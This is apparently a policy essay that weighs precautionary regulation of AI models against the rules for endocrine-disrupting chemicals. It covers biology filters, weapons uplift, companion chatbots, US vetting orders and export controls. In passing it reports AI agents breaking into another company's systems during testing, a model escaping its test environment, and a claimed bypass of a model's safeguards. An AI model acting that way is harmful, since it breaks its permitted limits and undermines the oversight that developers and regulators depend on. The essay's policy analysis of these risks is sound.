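When Anthropic relaxed the biology filters on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, it had a different kind of evidence, which was that the filters were stopping too many harmless requests. This showed that the restriction's drawbacks were larger than expected, but not whether the danger was smaller. Larger drawbacks are a legitimate reason to loosen a restriction, because the threshold for restricting depends on them. But the company should also measure what the narrower filters now let through.

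Restrictions on AI models more often carry over to the next model than end. Anthropic called its safeguards on Claude Opus 4 provisional, then applied the same level of protection to the stronger Opus models that followed. By the time anyone could prove that Opus 4 had not needed the safeguards, few people would have been using it. A review clause for AI should therefore apply to a level of capability rather than a named product.

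### Who pays for the studies and who controls them

European pesticide companies pay for most of the studies on their own products but don't fully control them. Since 2021 they have had to notify EFSA when they commission a study, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. In return, competitors can't use the company's data for a set period. The governments' version of the Omnibus would lengthen this period from 10 to 13 years for a first authorization of an ordinary product. That would reward companies for testing, but it would also keep cheaper competitors out for longer.

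AI developers pay for most of the tests on their new models, choose which tests to run and decide how much to publish. Governments fund some independent work, including the UK AI Security Institute's, but the institute's evaluators still rely on the companies for access before release. Outside researchers also need a developer's help to study a closed model with its safeguards switched off.

A register like EFSA's would be an easy improvement. Before running a test that will decide a release, the developer would record the test and the score that would change the decision. Registering every test would make little sense, because evaluators run many small ones and improve them as they go.

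A register would not fund slow trials like the one in Boston. A single developer has little reason to fund one, because its competitors would learn as much from the result and its own model would probably be out of date by the time the trial ended. Governments could fund the trials by charging all large developers a fee, and let an independent body choose the researchers. That body would have to plan each trial before the models existed and agree with the developers that participants could use the newest models available on the day the trial began.

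## Applying the Endocrine Society's rule to AI releases

In its 2025 statement, the Endocrine Society gives a rule for chemicals that is general enough to try on other products. If laboratory or observational studies indicate a strong possibility of harm, and proof in people would be slow or unethical to obtain, authorities should protect people without waiting for that proof. The Society has not applied the rule to AI and might not agree with doing so.

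The rule is older than the 2025 statement. *A Precautionary Approach to Reducing American Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals* (2014), a policy of the American Public Health Association, quotes nearly the same "strong possibility" wording from the Society's 2009 position statement.

The Endocrine Society justifies the rule on the grounds that better evidence is hard to get. The rule would therefore give no reason to act before the result if a harmless study could settle the question in a month.

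Under the rule, authorities should protect the public, especially vulnerable groups, and inform people so they can make their own decisions. The rule does not specify how, so holding back a product is only one option.

The Society counts only peer-reviewed studies, but developers publish most of the evidence about a new model in their own system cards, close to the day of release. An AI version of the rule would therefore have to accept developers' own tests, at least when outsiders can repeat them. The Society also thinks that some newer methods, such as computer models, are good enough to identify a hazard but not to show that a chemical is safe. An AI rule should treat capability evaluations the same way, since a low score is weak evidence of safety.

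### Weapons uplift resembles a rare accident

Whether the rule covers biological weapons depends on whether it must be strongly possible that a model can give dangerous help, or that somebody will use that help in an attack. Tests suggest that the best models can give dangerous help with knowledge and planning, though the evidence that they can help with practical laboratory work is much weaker. No laboratory study can establish the second claim.

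The Society's text refers to a strong possibility of "an adverse effect", meaning the harm itself. The closest equivalent for AI is an attack, and nobody has shown that an attack is strongly possible. A better argument for safeguards against weapons uplift is that the loss would be enormous, so even a small probability can justify a restriction. The Society's rule doesn't account for the size of the harm, so it is a poor guide to unlikely catastrophes.

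Waiting for direct proof of harm would be unacceptable, because the proof would be an attack. Regulators would also learn very little from years without one. Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack is one in 1,000 and a new model doubles it. A decade without an attack would then be almost as likely with the model (98 per cent) as without it (99 per cent).

Engineers have the same difficulty with dams and nuclear plants. They estimate the chance of each step that could lead to an accident, then add barriers at several of those steps. An attacker would have to want mass deaths, obtain materials, make the weapon and release it. Uplift trials provide evidence about making the weapon, but regulators need intelligence reports and checks on suppliers to judge the other steps.

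### Evidence about cyberattacks comes quickly

The reason for the rule mostly does not apply to cyberattacks. Investigators can observe attacks within weeks, without exposing volunteers to danger. They already have good evidence that attackers use AI, so a government can justify protective measures with an ordinary risk assessment.

The rule is still useful for a model that nobody outside the company has used. If laboratory tests show that the model finds security flaws much better than the models attackers already have, the company knows there is a strong possibility of harm before anyone has been harmed. It is then reasonable to give defenders the model first. But the head start should be short, because evidence from limited use will soon show whether the worry was justified.

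### Slow harm to users most resembles endocrine disruption

A companion chatbot is much closer to BPA in how it could cause harm. Many people use a chatbot a little every day, any harm would be slow and hard to trace in a single person, and children may be more vulnerable than adults.

Such effects can be large in total but hard to detect. Suppose 20 per cent of people are lonely and regular chatbot use raises this to 22 per cent. Among 100 million users, that would mean two million more lonely people. But researchers would need a trial of about 13,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

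Proof would therefore be slow, and some of the experiments would be hard to justify on children. It is debatable whether the existing studies indicate a *strong* possibility of harm. The best of them is the 12-month study of adults, and an official could reasonably judge it either way because the Society never defined "strong".

Chatbots differ from endocrine disruptors in ways that favour milder measures than a ban. The Society complains that people take in chemicals "without their knowledge", whereas most people know when they are talking to a chatbot and can stop, although a lonely person may find that difficult. Loneliness is often temporary, unlike damage to a developing organ. A developer can also change how a chatbot behaves, which a manufacturer can't do with BPA.

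Protection and further study would look quite different for the three harms:

| Harm | Protection that the rule would support | What further study would require |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | If dangerous help is enough to trigger the rule: filters on biology requests, vetted access for researchers, and no open release of a model with the dangerous ability | Trials with trained people, the newest models and harmless organisms, plus tests of other barriers, such as DNA suppliers' checks |
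| Cyberattacks | Early access for defenders and monitoring for misuse | Incident reports that name the model attackers used, and comparisons of attacks before and after a release |
| Slow harm to users | Stricter settings for children, limits on designs that discourage people from ending a conversation, and public information | Trials of several months in adults, studies that follow children for years, and access to companies' usage records |

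The rule best fits slow harm to users, but pre-release tests are least able to detect that kind of harm. The most suitable protections apply while people are using the product, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the rule to stop releases.

Researchers also can't get the usage records unless companies cooperate. One of the process rules Casper and colleagues recommend would make developers monitor a model after release and report regularly on its uses and effects. By their count in February 2025, only one of seven jurisdictions, the European Union, fully required this. Companies may fear that such reports will lead to tighter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence would still have to persuade lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information about what it consumes.

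### How AI models differ from chemicals

A body reacts to BPA automatically, so a laboratory effect is fairly direct evidence of what exposure might do. A model's ability to write malicious software is weaker evidence of future damage, because the damage depends on how many people choose to misuse the model. Governments can also try to deter those people. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

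The case for early restriction is weaker where the likely attackers are ordinary criminals, because the threat of punishment may deter them. That threat matters less for state-backed hackers beyond the reach of American courts, or for a biological attack, where punishment would come after the deaths. It doesn't help when a model misbehaves on its own.

The speed of AI development weakens the case for early restriction because a long review can deprive users of an entire generation of models. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the June order, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. But the speed also strengthens the case. Someone who insists on a conclusive study before any restriction will never restrict anything, because the developer will replace the model before the study finishes.

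The Endocrine Society wants chemical regulators to apply evidence of hazard from one chemical to others in the same group, so that they don't have to start again with each substitute. An AI regulator could likewise presume that a new model has the dangerous abilities of its predecessor unless the developer shows otherwise. The presumption is more reliable for abilities than for behaviour, since a developer may train a later model to be more honest or more careful.

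Competition weakens the case for restricting models that help attackers. A ban on BPA in French cans protects people in France whatever other countries do, because they eat from cans sold there, but a model published in China can help someone attack a hospital in Britain even if Britain restricts such models. Winter and Bullock add that strict rules may drive development to countries with less oversight. Competition matters little for companion chatbots, because a country that protects its own children from a harmful design gets most of the benefit even if no other country follows.

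The benefits of AI are also broader than those of a can lining, which does one job that other materials can often do. This generally weakens the case for early restriction, because a mistaken restriction would sacrifice more. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Safety researchers also work with models to learn how they fail, so withholding a model might delay methods that would make later ones safer. But these are mainly reasons to give researchers and defenders access, which a developer can do without releasing the model to everyone.

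### Restricting before release or before development

Food companies had used BPA for decades before regulators restricted it, whereas a government can judge an AI model before anyone depends on it. This strengthens the case for early restriction, because a delay causes the least disruption at that point. But it also means the regulator has no observational studies of the model, only laboratory tests and experience with earlier models.

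In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that even testing models before release is not enough. He points out that such tests have known weaknesses and that retraining a model to remove its safeguards can cost as little as $200. And if the tests do reveal a danger, the dangerous model already exists, so someone could steal it or release it by accident.

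Janků therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require guarantees of safety before development begins. Janků also wants countries to cooperate on AI to reduce the pressure to cut corners. As an example of that pressure, Janků cites a fatal 2018 crash involving Uber's self-driving car. Uber's engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look worse than its rivals.

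In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing, which supports the worry about models inside laboratories. But unreliable tests are a problem for Janků too. If evaluators can't reliably find a dangerous ability in a finished model, they will have even more trouble predicting it in one that nobody has built. A rule against building it would have to depend on evidence from similar systems. That evidence could be enough to stop a company from scaling up a model that has already escaped its test environment. It usually wouldn't show a strong possibility of harm from an entirely new kind of system.

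### Approval on the model of drugs

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants developers to bear the burden of proof. Under his proposal, companies would have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026; IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). He said on a podcast that satisfying the FDA costs a drug company something like a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement. The matter is urgent because people already use AI to improve AI, and Hinton guessed that things might be much worse within a year or two.

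Letting a regulator hold back a model without any evidence against it would go further than the "strong possibility" rule. It would be closer to the Endocrine Society's broader position that precaution is warranted when there is no conclusive evidence of safety.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, after trials on people who have the disease. A general-purpose model has no list of uses, so a regulator would have to test for a list of dangers and could miss any that weren't on it.

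Drug approval is also bad at catching harm that takes years to appear. The FDA approved DES for use in pregnancy in 1947, and no trial of ordinary length could have revealed the cancers that some of the women's daughters later developed. An approval system for AI would probably be most useful against abilities that evaluators can test in weeks, such as hacking, and least useful against gradual effects on users.

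*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes such a system on political grounds. It argues that an agency that decides when companies may release models is likely to come under their influence, and that politicians may use the agency to punish firms they dislike. Londoño thinks retaliation is especially likely because AI produces speech. This objection is serious because officials may care a great deal about how a chatbot answers questions about them, while they have little political interest in the lining of food cans.

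### The American licensing dispute

The United States came close to drug-style approval of AI models in 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, although some officials wanted the government to have early access but no power to block a release. Enterprise DNA's *White House Eyes Mandatory AI Model Vetting, FDA-Style* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the plan to drug approval.

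Trump then postponed the signing on the day of the ceremony, saying "I didn’t like certain aspects of it" (quoted in Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), he feared the order would weaken American companies' lead over China. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

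The order that Trump signed in June set up a voluntary system with three main parts:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered".
2. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, so that those partners can strengthen their defences.

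The order states that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it provides no review of whether a model helps with biological weapons or harms users.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. According to Londoño, Anthropic found the ban so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter safeguards.

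The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how OpenAI responded. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, then got permission for a broad launch in July. The Center, a think tank usually aligned with the Democrats, argues that the voluntary system had become compulsory in practice, because developers had seen what happened to Anthropic.

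The export controls were a real case of early restriction, but they did not follow the Society's rule. Londoño reports that another company had claimed to have found a way round Fable's safeguards, that the government relied on verbal evidence, and that there was no report of an evaluation by experts. The restriction may still have been justified, and the Center accepts that it may have been legitimate. But without a published standard or published evidence, outsiders can't check the decision, and other developers can't tell how to avoid the same restriction. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government had still not published its framework.

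The two think tanks disagree about much else, but both want Congress to write the rules. Londoño considers drug-style approval a bad model for AI, but prefers its public reasons and rights of appeal to an unwritten system. The Center would consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn it. A temporary power suits incomplete evidence well, provided the law also specifies how strong the evidence must be.

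The White House has since obtained more promises from developers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. Independent auditors could supply some of the evidence that was missing in June. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

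### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues reach their conclusion that states must already regulate the risk of human extinction by AI roughly as follows:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally accept that the probability is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies to threats to human existence as well as to the environment.
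3. Under human rights law, states must take active steps to protect the right to life.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI even though the science is unsettled.

The second step is the most doubtful. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of international law. The case concerned the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. A state could therefore accept a duty of precaution and still have to show that a particular restriction rests on evidence.

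The first step sets the standard of proof very low. Druzin and colleagues sometimes call the risk "non-trivial" and sometimes only "non-zero", but a duty to act on any risk above zero would cover almost every powerful technology. They also cite a survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that these researchers put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or higher, but respondents judged only whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible, not how probable it was.

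If the argument worked, it would apply to China and the United States alike, unlike national rules. This would partly answer the worry that a cautious country only helps its rivals. The duty would be hard to enforce, since neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It would also do little for lonely users, because it concerns threats to life.

### Resilience and reversible options

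In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour strengthening society's defences over restricting models. They argue that limits on who can have a model are hard to enforce and, if they fail, leave people exposed. A model can't detect whether the persuasive email it writes will be used to advertise shoes or steal passwords, so an email provider's filter is a better place to stop the fraud.

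Chemical regulators can rarely make people resilient to a hazard. They can't make a fetus resistant to BPA, so they have to reduce exposure. The possibility of resilience weakens the case for restricting AI early, but only where the defences will be ready in time. This argument is most convincing for cyberattacks. The June order, for instance, told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Defences against biological weapons take longer, and it isn't obvious what resilience to a companion chatbot would involve.

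Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions partly on principle. Tokson quotes their view that governments should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. The principle would also have ruled out the BPA ban, because the German scientists who rejected EFSA's limit were reasonable people. Someone who supports the ban can't consistently use the same principle against limits on AI.

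Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare now and restrict later if necessary, but they don't trust the market to keep people safe either. They say companies have good reasons to avoid a disaster, but competition pushes them to hurry, and people who are not their customers would bear much of the harm.

The export controls are a good argument for preparing legal powers in advance. The government wanted to act against a particular danger, but it used a law designed to keep technology from foreigners, and everyone lost access to the models. With a more suitable law, it might have restricted only the dangerous function or given Anthropic a deadline to fix the safeguards.

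Keeping options open sometimes means delaying a release. A government can withdraw permission for a model that runs on its developer's computers, so releasing it early leaves most later choices available. A developer that delays an open-weight model can still publish the parameters next year, but can never take them back once they are published. For the most capable open models, Winter and Bullock's own reasoning therefore supports a temporary delay, even though they present their approach as an alternative to precaution.
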